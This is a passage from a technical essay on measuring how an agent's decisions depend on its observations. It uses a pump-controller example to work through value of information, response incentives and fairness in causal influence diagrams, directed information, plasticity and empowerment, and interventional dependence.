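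If the info path has colliders, the proof encodes the information about utility so that the agent can recover it only by combining its observations. Take the path X → W ← V → utility, in which the agent also observes the collider W. Let X and V be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, and let W be 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. The agent scores 1 for matching V and 0 otherwise. If it sees X = 1 and W = 0, it can infer that V = 1. It can't learn anything about V from either observation alone, so without X its expected score can't exceed 0.5. A path with more colliders works the same way, with another independent coin at every fork, and the agent needs all the observations to work out the last coin. The fault light example is milder because the fault that obscures the water level in the gauge reading seldom occurs.

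A requisite observation can be worthless over a whole range of ordinary probabilities. In the pump controller example, the gauge was worth nothing when the tank was high on 95% of mornings, and it is still worth nothing at 94% or 96%, or if its accuracy is slightly higher or lower. By contrast, Christopher Meek showed in 1995 that variables connected in the graph are dependent under almost every choice of probabilities. Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a similar result probably holds for incentives, but the pump controller is a counterexample for the value of information.

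### Response incentives

An observation can matter because it is informative, and value of information measures this. A variable can also matter because it changes what the agent does, even if the agent never sees it. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on the variable would change the decision in some circumstances.

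They make "in some circumstances" exact by moving all the randomness into background variables, such as the gauge's fault. We can then hold the background fixed and compare the same day with and without the intervention. On a day with no fault and a low tank, filling the tank would make the gauge read high, and the controller would choose the high setting. The tank therefore has a response incentive even though the controller cannot observe it.

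The graphical criterion uses the *reduced graph*, which is the original graph without the information links that are nonrequisite under the test above. The original graph allows a response incentive on a variable exactly when the reduced graph has a directed path from that variable to the decision. In the pump's reduced graph, the tank, the fault and the gauge have directed paths to the setting, but the display does not.

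Soundness follows from the earlier result that at least one optimal policy doesn't depend on nonrequisite observations. If the reduced graph has no path from a variable to the decision, changing that variable can't affect the decision under that policy.

The proof of completeness reuses the coins and adds a variable that works like a power switch for the signal. The switch is always on, so the agent learns nothing by observing it, and it has no value of information. But turning it off would blank the signal and leave the agent guessing, so its decision would sometimes have to differ.

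An observation can therefore have a response incentive even when it is immaterial. The gauge is immaterial to a controller with an exact display, but it still has a response incentive. Changing the gauge also changes the display, and every optimal policy must depend on at least one of them.

Unlike the test for requisite observations, the criterion also requires the arrows to be causal. If we reverse the arrow between tank and gauge, so that the gauge determines the water level, we can choose probabilities that reproduce the same table of days, and the gauge is still worth 0.4. But the tank no longer has a directed path to the setting, so the criterion would wrongly imply that filling the tank could never change an optimal controller's decision.

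### The grade-prediction example

A response incentive may be desirable, as when an agent should respond to a shutdown request, or it may be a warning sign. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the second case with a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions but does not want the model to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender.

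The diagram has these arrows:

- race → high school → education → grade
- high school → predicted grade and gender → predicted grade (information links)
- grade → accuracy and predicted grade → accuracy

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school but not their race. In this imaginary population, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and gender affects none of these.

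Gender is nonrequisite because its only arrow leads to the predicted grade, so it provides no information about the actual grade. The high school is requisite because the path from high school through education and grade to accuracy is open. Deleting the link from gender gives the reduced graph, which still contains the path race → high school → predicted grade. The graph therefore allows a response incentive on race but not on gender.

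Race nevertheless has no value of information. If the analyst adds an arrow from race to the prediction, the high school or the prediction blocks every path from race to accuracy. A model that already receives the school as an input would not predict more accurately if it also received the student's race.

Now suppose the university removes high school from the model's inputs. No path from race to the prediction remains, so there can no longer be a response incentive on race. But the path from race through high school, education and grade to accuracy is now open, so race could now have value of information.

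To illustrate the size of the effects, suppose applicants are split equally between two racial groups. In the first group, 80% went to Hill School and the rest to Valley School, and in the second group the proportions are reversed. Whatever their race, 80% of Hill students and 20% of Valley students get high grades. The model predicts "high" or "low" and scores 1 if it is right.

| | Model sees high school and gender | Model sees gender only |
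|---|---|---|
| Best expected accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Best accuracy if the model also sees race | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Value of information of race | 0 | 0.18 |
| Response incentive on race | Yes | No |
| Response incentive on gender | No | No |

In the first design, every optimal policy predicts high grades for Hill students and low grades for Valley students. If applicants in the first group had belonged to the second, 20% rather than 80% of them would have gone to Hill School, so at least 60% of them would have received a lower prediction. The second design avoids this, but in this example its model predicts no better than a coin toss.

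*Counterfactual fairness*, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, makes the complaint about the first design precise. Let A be a sensitive attribute, o the agent's observations and D its decision. A policy is counterfactually fair if, for every decision d and every pair of values a and a′,

P(D = d under do(A = a′) | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a)

The right-hand side is the probability of the decision for people with attribute a and observations o. The left-hand side is the probability that the same people would have received that decision if their attribute had been a′. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually *unfair* with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive.

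This is narrower than Kusner and colleagues' graphical condition, which says that a decision can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if the attribute is upstream of it. Gender and race are both upstream of the prediction in the first design, so a policy could be unfair with respect to either. Only race has a response incentive, so an accurate model has to be unfair with respect to race but not gender. A model could still be unfair with respect to gender without an incentive, for example if it picked up a chance correlation between gender and grades from a small training set.

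The value of information is less closely tied to this kind of fairness, but it can give early warning of unfairness. In the second design, the model doesn't receive race as an input, and race has a value of information of 0.18, so any proxy for race in the data, such as a home address, is likely to affect the predictions.

Two decision-makers can have the same response incentive on a variable even though only one of them would gain from observing it directly. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper illustrates this with the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a higher proportion of men than of women in the 1970s. The explanation was that women applied to more competitive departments. The paper imagines two universities that both base admission on the applicant's choice of department. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students, while the other uses department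 as a covert way to admit fewer women. The path from gender through department to admission is the same in both, so both diagrams allow a response incentive on gender. Only the second university could gain from learning an applicant's gender directly. To tell the two apart, one has to know the university's real objective, which an outsider may not. The developers of a machine learning system are better placed because they chose its objective.

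### Several decisions

Many agents decide more than once, and when they make a later decision they may or may not remember what they saw and did earlier. An influence diagram can show this with arrows called information links. The agent remembers an earlier observation when making a later decision only if an information link runs from that observation to that decision.

The single-decision test extends most easily to *soluble* graphs. A graph is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each one doesn't depend on the rules the agent followed at earlier decisions. The graph of an agent that remembers everything is always soluble, and so are the graphs of some agents that forget.

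Suppose a night clerk checks the water level and leaves a red or green card for a morning operator, who chooses the pump setting. If the operator can also see the water level, he can choose well without knowing what the cards mean, and the graph is soluble. If he sees only the card, his best rule depends on the clerk's rule, since red might mean low or high, and the graph is *insoluble*.

In 2000, Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed applying the test repeatedly to soluble graphs, because deleting one arrow can make another deletable. If the operator can see the water level himself, the clerk's observation of the level looks requisite at first, since the clerk's card could influence the operator and hence the score. But the operator learns nothing new from the card, so the analyst deletes the arrow from card to operator. The clerk's decision then has no path to the score, so the analyst can also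 delete the arrow from water level to clerk. The analyst continues until every remaining arrow passes the test, and the final graph is the same whatever the order of deletion.

Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that this procedure is sound. In 2022 van Merwijk and colleagues proved that it is also complete for soluble graphs. In such a graph, an observed chance variable can have positive value of information for a decision exactly when its arrow remains after the procedure. They also added the procedure to PyCID, an open-source library for analysing influence diagrams.

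The matching-coin construction is not enough to prove this, because a later decision can make up for an earlier one. Suppose two players on a team each make one decision. Both see a coin, the first can send the second a signal, and the team scores if the second names the coin's side correctly. The first player's view of the coin doesn't help the team, because the second player can name the side he sees.

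The fix is to make the second player depend on the first player's choice. Two boxes, numbered 0 and 1, each contain a random bit. The first player picks a box, and the second player learns which box it was and what it contains. He must then name a box and state its contents. The team gets one point if the stated contents are right and another if the number of the named box matches the coin. The team can be sure of both points only if the first player picked the matching box, so she needs to see the coin. If she can't, she picks the right box half the time. The rest of the time, the second player does best to name the matching box and guess its contents, which earns 1.5 points on average. The team's best expected score falls from 2 to 1.75, so seeing the coin is worth 0.25 points to the first player. The general proof adds a similar puzzle for each later decision on the path and solves the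 whole problem backwards from the last decision.

The theorem has one exception: an agent's memory of its own past decisions. Suppose an agent decides twice and its utility depends on both choices, for example by scoring 1 if they match. The arrow from the first decision to the second survives the test. But the agent can plan to choose "left" both times, so it doesn't need to remember its first choice. Remembering the first decision has no value here, whatever the utilities are.

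A remembered decision *can* be valuable if it carries information about something else. The operator who sees only the clerk's card is an example. The two of them can score 1 with the card and 0.5 without it, so the card is worth 0.5 even though it only records an earlier decision. Carey and colleagues use a problem of this form to show what earlier methods could not settle. The completeness theorem of 2022 doesn't cover it, because the graph is insoluble and the observation is a decision. Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 test, the strongest known for insoluble graphs, can't rule the observation out, but nobody had shown that every observation the test fails to rule out can be useful.

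Under Lee and Bareinboim's test, observations are useless if several conditions all hold. Carey and colleagues proved that the first condition is necessary for a wide class of graphs. The condition is roughly that, once the agent's actions and other observations are known, learning which rule the agent was following would reveal nothing more about the outcome. If this condition fails for every observation in the graph, and every observation passes the single-decision test, then each observation is material in some problem that fits the graph. The result covers remembered decisions as well as chance variables.

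It is still not known whether the remaining conditions are necessary, so for some insoluble graphs we cannot say whether an observation could ever be useful. Proving necessity is hard because an agent with several decisions can pass along information that the construction is meant to hide. In one graph, Carey and colleagues try to force a decision to rely on a particular bit by hiding that bit from its other observations. The agent gets around this by splitting the bit between two intermediate decisions, so that neither reveals it alone but a later decision can recover it by comparing them. They could not find a construction that prevents this, nor did they prove that none exists.

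### Where the graph comes from, and how strong the incentive is

These conclusions all assume that the graph is correct. In the grade-prediction example, one more arrow, from gender to education, would make gender requisite and allow a response incentive on it. Everitt and colleagues accept that needing to know the causal relationships is a weakness, but point out that a system's designers often know many of them already because they chose its inputs and objective.

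An analyst who is unsure about a causal arrow between two chance variables should draw it. A variable can have an arrow from another and still not depend on it, so the larger graph covers both possibilities. If the test shows that an observation is useless in the larger graph, it is also useless in the smaller one. This doesn't apply to information links, since giving the agent another observation can make an existing one useful, as the gauge did for the fault light. Diagrams are also poorly suited to cases in which an early event determines which later influences exist. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues recommended decision trees for those cases, although trees are less compact.

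The other main limit is that a diagram shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it would be. The diagram for the pump's alarm is the same in the building where the alarm is worth 0.02 and in the one where it is worth 0.99.

Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, propose a measure that requires more information than a bare graph but less than a full calculation. It uses a decision tree that gives the probability of every chance event but no payoffs. The measure is the largest factor by which extra information could multiply the agent's best expected payoff, across all possible non-negative payoffs. If a used car is equally likely to be good or bad and the buyer can't tell which, a perfect inspection has a factor of 2. A low factor guarantees that the information can't help much, whatever the agent wants.

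Finding the factor can take a lot of computation. Deciding whether the factor reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, even with perfect information and an agent that forgets nothing, so no efficient general method is known. The problem becomes manageable if the agent never confuses more than a few situations with one another.

The pump's alarm also has a factor of 2, although pipes burst on only 1% of days, because a high payoff on those days can make up for their rarity. If the payoff is 99 for stopping on a burst day, 1 for running on a sound day and 0 for a mistake, the controller's expected payoff is 1.98 with the alarm and 0.99 without it. The factor is the same for both buildings, so we still need their actual losses to compare them.

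## Mutual and directed information between observations and actions

Value of information and influence diagrams both concern what an ideal agent could gain from an observation. To measure how far an actual controller's decisions reflect its observations, an engineer can calculate the mutual information between them from the controller's log, without a utility function.

### The pump controller in bits

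The controller chooses each of the two pump settings on half of all mornings, so its choice has an entropy of 1 bit. The gauge reading removes all of that uncertainty, because the setting always follows it. The water level removes less, because when the tank is low, the controller chooses the low setting with probability 0.9. That leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information between the water level and the setting is 0.531 bits.

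The alarm removes all uncertainty about whether the pump will run. That uncertainty is only 0.081 bits of entropy, because the controller stops the pump on 1% of days.

| Observation or state | Decision | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge | Setting | 1 |
| Display | Setting | 1 |
| Tank | Setting | 0.53 |
| Alarm | Run or stop | 0.08 |

The tank affects the setting only through the gauge, and processing a signal can't add information about its source, so the tank and the setting share at most the 0.531 bits that the tank and the gauge share. If the controller reversed every gauge reading, it would score 0.1 on average instead of 0.9, but the table would be the same.

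### Overlapping observations

The display has a full bit of mutual information with the setting, although the controller never uses it. To find out what the display adds once the gauge is known, we need *conditional mutual information*:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X when Z is already known. Suppose a gauge reading fully determines a controller's setting, and a display shows an exact copy of that reading. Once you know either reading, the setting has no uncertainty left, so the other adds 0 bits. You therefore can't tell from a log of the readings and settings whether the controller reads the gauge or the display.

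A small difference between the copies is enough to separate them. If the display miscopies one reading in five at random, it has 0.278 bits of mutual information with the setting on its own. Given the display, the gauge adds the other 0.722 bits, while the display still adds nothing given the gauge.

Conditioning can also reveal a dependence that plain mutual information misses. Suppose a controller has a working fault light and reverses the gauge reading whenever the light is on, so it always chooses the right setting. The light and the setting have zero mutual information because faults are equally common at both water levels, so an engineer who checked each instrument separately would conclude that the light made no difference. Given the gauge reading, however, their mutual information is 0.469 bits.

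### Estimating mutual information from a log

The figures so far use known probabilities. An engineer who has only a log must use observed frequencies instead, which gives a *plug-in* estimate. Even if two variables are unrelated, chance makes some combinations slightly too common in any finite log. The true mutual information is then zero, and the estimate can't be negative, so these chance deviations can only push it up.

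Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error from the fact that plug-in entropies are too low. For a variable with r possible values and n independent records, the shortfall is about (r − 1)/(2n) nats. Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), and the joint entropy has the largest shortfall because it has the most cells, one for each of the rs combinations. Subtracting it therefore leaves an overestimate of about

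(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n) nats

For two binary variables and 100 days, this is 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits. It grows quickly with the number of values each variable can take. If a controller chooses among five settings and ignores a dial with 20 possible readings, then after 500 days the dial and the setting will appear to share about 0.11 bits, more than the alarm's true 0.08 bits.

Subtracting the expected error doesn't change the estimate's spread, so a small positive corrected estimate is weak evidence of a relationship. For unrelated variables, 2n times the uncorrected estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. In the dial example, unrelated variables would give an uncorrected estimate of about 0.11 ± 0.02 bits, so an uncorrected estimate of 0.2 bits would be strong evidence of a relationship.

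The formula assumes that every combination of values can occur. The pump's gauge and setting always match, so only two of their four combinations appear, and the same derivation then gives an *under*estimate of 1/(2n) nats. Rare observations are a bigger problem because they may be missing from the data. There is a 37% chance that no pipe bursts in 100 days, and the estimate for the alarm is then exactly zero.

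Mutual information is hard to estimate when it is large, even from long records. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) reports the errors of seven estimators on artificial data with known true values. In one set of tests, with 10,000 samples, the best estimator was off by 0.15 when the true value was 5 and by 3.93 when it was 10.

### When actions change later observations

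Most agents affect what they see next. Suppose the pump setting now affects the next morning's water level. After a low setting, the gauge reads high nine times in ten, and after a high setting, it reads low nine times in ten. The example covers Monday and Tuesday, and Monday's reading is equally likely to be low or high.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it does not separate the effect of observations on actions from the effect of actions on observations. For example, if a controller ignores its gauge and chooses its setting each morning by tossing a coin, a measure of how much its decisions depend on its observations should be zero. But Tuesday's reading reflects Monday's setting, so the mutual information between the two days' readings and settings is 0.531 bits.

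*Directed information* separates them. James Massey defined it in 1990, and *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Hans Marko on two-way communication. Let Oᵢ be the observation at step i and Aᵢ the action that follows it. Then

I(O → A) = Σᵢ I(O₁…Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

Directed information from observations to actions is a sum with one term per action. Each term measures how much the observations so far reveal about that action, beyond what earlier actions reveal. The term leaves out observations made after the action, so it doesn't count the action's effect on them. For two time steps, the sum is I(O₁;A₁) + I(O₁,O₂;A₂|A₁).

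Suppose a controller chooses its setting by coin toss on Monday and follows the gauge on Tuesday. Monday's setting doesn't depend on the gauge, so the first term is 0. Someone who knows Monday's setting can predict Tuesday's with probability 0.9, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Tuesday's reading removes all of it, so the second term, and therefore the directed information from observations to actions, is 0.469 bits.

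In the other direction, the only possible influence is from Monday's setting to Tuesday's reading, so the directed information is I(A₁;O₂|O₁) = 0.531 bits. The two figures add up to 1 bit, which is the mutual information between the readings and the settings. Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that this always holds, and called it a conservation law:

I(O;A) = I(O → A) + I(A → later O)

| Controller | Observations to actions | Actions to later observations | Mutual information |
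|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin on both days | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Tosses a coin, then follows the gauge | 0.469 | 0.531 | 1 |
| Follows the gauge on both days | 1.469 | 0 | 1.469 |

*The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) concludes that mutual information overstates one-way influence whenever there is feedback. It also describes directed information as the information lost by wrongly assuming that the first sequence does not influence the second.

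Directed information measures "influence" as what one sequence adds to a prediction of the other, which need not match the effect of changing that sequence. This is why the last row has a zero even though all three controllers' settings have the same effect on the next day's water level. When the controller follows its gauge on Monday, anyone who has seen Monday's reading already knows Monday's setting, so the setting adds nothing to a prediction of Tuesday's reading.

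It also depends on which variables are in the log. If the engineers recorded only the display and the settings, the directed information between them would be as high as for the gauge. *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* questions whether such measures define causation, because they seem to ignore hidden common causes, but it credits work by Maxim Raginsky connecting directed information to causal graphs.

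### Plasticity

Abel and colleagues use directed information to measure an agent's *plasticity*, its capacity to adapt to what it experiences. William James wrote in 1890 that a plastic structure yields to an influence, but not all at once. Neuroscientists use the term for changes in neural circuits, and machine learning researchers study how neural networks lose plasticity during training.

To follow such a loss, one has to measure plasticity over part of an agent's life, whereas Massey's formula always starts at the first step. Abel and colleagues therefore generalise it to any two windows of time. For observations from step j to step k and actions from step m to step n,

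I(Oⱼ…Oₖ → Aₘ…Aₙ) = Σᵢ I(Oⱼ…Oᵣ ; Aᵢ | O₁…Oⱼ₋₁, A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

where i runs from the larger of j and m up to n, and r is the smaller of i and k. The formula conditions on observations from before the window because an early event might cause both a later observation and a later action, which would then be related without either influencing the other. If all the observations come after the actions, the result is zero.

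Results for adjoining windows can be added. For the controller that follows its gauge on both days, Monday's reading contributes 1 bit to Monday's setting and nothing to Tuesday's setting once Monday's setting is known. Tuesday's reading contributes 0.469 bits to Tuesday's setting, for a total of 1.469 bits, as shown in the table.

A system's measured plasticity can depend on the time window. Hadi (2026), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, describes a seminar at which Abel discussed the plasticity of large language models. Within one conversation, a model may be highly plastic because its output depends heavily on the text it has received. Abel said its plasticity would be zero over weeks or months if its weights did not change. The result also depends on whether the measure tracks the influence of observations on the agent's actions or on its *policy*. The pump controller's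 settings respond to its gauge, but the rule it follows never changes, so a measure of influence on its policy would give zero.

In full, an agent's plasticity is the highest value that the generalised directed information takes across a given set of environments. If the set contains only one environment, plasticity measures how much the agent's actions actually reflect its observations there. It is closer to a capacity for larger sets, and adding environments can't lower it.

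The alarm example shows why the maximum is useful. In the actual building, the decision to run the pump has 0.081 bits of plasticity a day. If the set also includes a building whose pipes burst on half of all days, the maximum for the same policy is 1 bit, the most possible with two actions. Taking the maximum therefore removes the penalty for rare events, but the result may describe an environment that the agent will never meet, and it depends on which environments the analyst included.

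Abel and colleagues prove that an agent has positive plasticity in an environment exactly when, at some step, learning the observations would reduce uncertainty about its action. Several kinds of agent have zero plasticity in every environment:

- agents that always use the same probabilities for their actions, including agents that act completely at random
- agents that carry out a sequence fixed in advance
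- agents whose actions depend only on how much time has passed or on their own earlier actions

Abel presented a test with a two-armed bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown chances of paying out. The agent usually picked the option with the better estimated payout, but sometimes picked at random. Its plasticity fell as the share of random choices rose, and reached zero when every choice was random, because such an agent never acts on the evidence it comes across.

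### Empowerment and the limit on having both

Swapping observations and actions in the definition gives *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions influence its later observations. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 as the highest mutual information that any sequence of actions, chosen in advance, could have with the observation that follows it. Abel and colleagues instead use their generalised directed information, which also covers agents that adjust their actions as they go.

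Their definition treats an environment as the same kind of function as an agent, except that it returns probabilities for observations instead of actions. Swapping the labels "observation" and "action" turns one into the other, so an environment also has plasticity and empowerment. The agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment because both are the directed information from observations to actions. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so Alice's influence on Bob's play is the same quantity as Bob's responsiveness to Alice.

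This identity follows almost directly from the definitions, and the published version by Abel and colleagues presents a different theorem as the main result: there is an upper limit on the sum of an agent's plasticity and its empowerment. By the conservation law, the two add up to the mutual information between the observations and the actions, given what came before. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. For any pair of windows, therefore,

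plasticity + empowerment ≤ the smaller of (number of observations × log |O|) and (number of actions × log |A|)

where |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions. The paper prints the window lengths as differences between end points, which is one too few because the windows include both ends. Read literally, it would give a limit of zero for a single day, when the pump controller already has 1 bit of plasticity.

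For two days with two readings and two settings, the limit is 2 bits. The controller that tosses a coin and then follows the gauge uses only 1 bit, so it could have more of both plasticity and empowerment. An agent must trade one for the other only at the limit. The trade-off also applies only within one pair of windows, so an agent can alternate between periods of high plasticity and periods of high empowerment. At the seminar, the psychologist Alison Gopnik compared this to development in many species, where the young are highly plastic and have little control, and adults are the reverse.

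Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of n + 1 rooms, numbered 0 to n. Each room has a light and a lever, and the mouse sees only the light in the room it is in. In room i, pulling the lever determines the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin toss does. In room 0 the light is random. In room n the mouse controls the light completely, so seeing it gives the mouse no information beyond what its own action already determined.

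For a simplified numerical example of the rooms in between, suppose there are five rooms and the mouse chooses at random whether to try to turn the light on or off.

| Room | Chance that the light matches the mouse's choice | Information from choice to light (bits) | Uncertainty left in the light (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows the most that the light could add to the mouse's next decision. It measures the opportunity for plasticity rather than plasticity itself, because a mouse that ignored the light would have no plasticity in any room. If the coin's bias drifted over the months, a mouse that stayed in room 4 could never find out.

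### Deterministic environments

Under this definition, every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, an odd consequence that Abel and colleagues acknowledge. Each observation follows from the earlier actions, so once those are known, the observations can't add any information about the next action.

Suppose a tank alternates between low and high every day, and a controller chooses its setting from a gauge that is never wrong. Anyone who knows the schedule can predict the controller's settings without looking at the gauge, so its plasticity is zero. A controller with no gauge that simply alternated its settings would produce the same log and have the same plasticity, but only the controller with the gauge would change its setting at once if someone filled the tank on a low day.

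Abel and colleagues reply that a deterministic environment could not have unfolded differently, so the agent has no alternatives to respond to. They compare this to a causal account of plasticity that permits no interventions, and suggest treating a set of environments as the results of different interventions on one original environment.

This is a reasonable account of what the number means, but it implies that a zero may be due to the environment and not the agent. A larger set of environments does not always help. Suppose the set contains two tanks that both alternate, one starting low and the other starting high. The controller behaves differently in each, but its plasticity is zero in both. The maximum over the set is therefore also zero, because the definition does not compare behaviour across environments. Plasticity reflects this difference only if the set includes a random environment,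 such as one that chooses between the two schedules by a coin toss at the start. The controller's plasticity is then 1 bit, all of it from the first morning.

The second part of their reply is that a variant based on an agent's memories or beliefs would avoid the problem. An agent that can remember only five observations has forgotten some of its history by the seventh step, so a deterministic environment may look random to it. But that randomness exists only from the agent's standpoint. If the agent is deterministic too, anyone who knows the whole set-up can predict its memories as well as its actions, so the entropy of both is zero. The variant therefore needs probabilities that represent what the forgetful agent itself can predict, and Abel and colleagues leave the details to future work. According to Hadi, Abel was also cautious about equating the measure with causation in the interventionist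 sense, and mentioned that his colleague Jonathan Richens was thinking about a more explicitly causal version.

### An agent built to maximise plasticity

If plasticity is part of what makes something an agent, one might try to build agents that seek it. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, work out how to do this for an agent that can observe the full state of its environment. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation as an immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever situation comes next. Theirs is

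V(s, a) = max E[ log( π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a) ) + γ V(s′, a′) ]

Here s and a are the previous state and action, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the agent's response to it. The maximum is over policies π, and γ is a discount factor, set to 0.9 in the experiments. q is the probability of a′ averaged over the new states that could have followed s and a. The logarithm is positive when the agent is more likely to choose a′ in this particular state than on average. Its expected value is the mutual information between the new state and the response, given the previous state and action.

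Lucas and Precup prove that solving the equation by repeated approximation always leads to the same solution, and that the agent never needs to randomise. The calculation is still demanding because the average q depends on the responses to all possible new states, so those responses must be chosen together. With four actions and 15 possible new states, there are more than a billion combinations to compare. Lucas and Precup reduce the work by discarding any combination that produces the same average as a better one.

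Lucas and Precup's smallest test has two states and two actions. In state 1 the agent's action determines the next state, but in state 0 it has no influence. The solution is to take action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1, which always leads from state 1 back to state 0. They report that this policy has about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

The figure of 0.92 is hard to reconcile with Massey's formula. Under this policy, state 0 always follows state 1, so anyone who sees the agent's action in state 1 can predict its next action with certainty, and the next observation adds no information about that action. The long-run directed information therefore can't exceed about 0.69 bits per step, whatever the probability of leaving state 0. A choice between two actions with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 has an entropy of 0.92 bits, so the reported number may be the mutual information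 between state and action, calculated without conditioning on earlier actions.

Lucas and Precup acknowledge a separate difference between their equation and the original definition. Early in the calculation, several policies had the same value under the equation but different amounts of total plasticity. The equation counts only the response to the newest state and discounts later steps, while Massey's sum weights every step equally and includes delayed responses to earlier observations. A policy that is optimal for the equation may therefore not have the highest plasticity as Abel and colleagues define it.

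One experiment uses a grid of 35 squares with two rooms. In one room, every move takes the agent to a random square in the same room. In the other, the agent goes exactly where it chooses. It starts outside both and can cross a bridge into either. In simulations, the plasticity-maximising agent headed for the room with random moves.

This follows from the reward. In the orderly room, the agent's own moves determine where it will be, so its position gives it no new information to respond to. In the noisy room, it can adopt an arbitrary rule, such as "go north from these squares and south from those", so that each random landing determines its next move. With four directions, the reward for this can reach 2 bits per step, even though the moves don't affect where the agent lands and the agent learns nothing useful elsewhere.

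Maximising plasticity by itself is therefore a poor way to get an agent that adapts well. Responding to observations raises the measure whether or not the response achieves anything, as with a pump controller that reverses every reading. Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much control an agent can gain from the information it uses, but the agent must also respond in the right way to reach that limit. *Quantifying plasticity* (2026) similarly holds that plasticity in the biological sense is neither good nor bad in itself, because its value depends on the direction of the changes it allows. *A theory of plasticity* (2026) defines plasticity neutrally, by how little a system's present state restricts the alternatives open to it. By that definition, a system can be plastic even while it is not changing.

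Abel and colleagues suggest balancing plasticity against empowerment rather than maximising it. Lucas and Precup, who left out all other rewards to isolate plasticity's effect, cite the aim of keeping both above some critical level. That aim would rule out staying in the noisy room, where the agent has no empowerment. It would still allow an agent to divide its time between random landings in one room and aimless walks in the other, which would give it enough plasticity and empowerment overall but accomplish nothing. The aim allows this because it gives the agent no purpose, and Hadi reports that Abel agrees the framework lacks goals.

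Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, also uses directed information from observations to actions, but warns that a high value may reflect quick reactions instead of learning. He proposes reporting it alongside how much the agent's internal parameters change. For the reward, he prefers *learning progress*, the amount by which the agent's predictions improve. An agent with that reward has no reason to stay in the noisy room, because experience won't help it predict where it lands next.

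## Changing an observation and watching the action

The pump controller's log can't show whether the controller reads the gauge or the display, because the two always match. An engineer can find out in one morning by setting the display to high while the gauge reads low. The current controller still chooses the low setting in this test, so it isn't following the display.

### Interventional dependence

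*Interventional dependence* is how far the distribution of an agent's decisions changes when someone sets an observation by intervention and leaves the policy alone. For two values o and o′ of an observation O, we take the probability of each action a under both interventions, add up the absolute differences, and halve the total:

dependence = ½ Σₐ |P(a | do(O=o)) − P(a | do(O=o′))|

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no action in common. It also determines how well someone could guess the observation from the action. Suppose the engineer tosses a coin to decide which of the two values to set, and a colleague who sees only the action guesses which it was. If the dependence is d, the colleague's best guess is right with probability (1 + d)/2.

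| Variable the engineer sets | Effect on the decision | Interventional dependence | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge | The low setting always follows a low reading and never a high one | 1 | 1 |
| Display | The controller chooses the low setting half the time either way | 0 | 1 |
| Tank | The low setting has probability 0.9 at a low level and 0.1 at a high level | 0.8 | 0.53 |
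| Alarm | The pump stops if the alarm is lit and runs if it is dark | 1 | 0.08 |

Intervening reverses the ranking of the display and the alarm. Changing the display has no effect on the pump, although the display's mutual information with the pump's setting is a full bit. Lighting the alarm always stops the pump, even though the alarm rarely lights by itself. The calculation also works for variables that aren't observations, such as the tank. *Info Intervention* (2019) says that one variable has a causal effect on another if setting the first to two different values gives the second two different distributions. Interventional dependence measures the size of that difference.

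### Total and direct effects

Turning the gauge's needle also changes the display, which copies the gauge. The gauge's figure of 1 is therefore a *total effect*, which covers every path from the gauge to the decision. To find the *direct effect*, the experimenter turns the needle while holding the agent's other observations constant.

The distinction matters for telling similar controllers apart. Suppose one controller follows the gauge, another follows the display, and a third chooses the high setting only if both read high. In ordinary operation, all three make the same decisions.

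| Controller | Gauge, display free to copy it | Gauge, display fixed at low | Gauge, display fixed at high | Display alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the gauge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the display | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| High only if both read high | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The gauge's total effect is 1 for every controller, so an engineer who only changed the gauge reading would learn no more than she could from the log. For the cautious controller, no single number describes the gauge's direct effect, because it depends on where she fixes the display. The gauge has no effect on the controller's action when the display is fixed at low, and it fully determines the action when the display is fixed at high.

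### Effects that cancel out

Suppose the controller has the fault light from the previous section. It follows the gauge when the light is off and does the opposite when the light is on. Switching the light by hand, without touching the gauge, then changes the setting every morning. But the interventional dependence is zero, because the gauge reads low half the time and so the controller chooses the low setting on half of all mornings whether the light is on or off.

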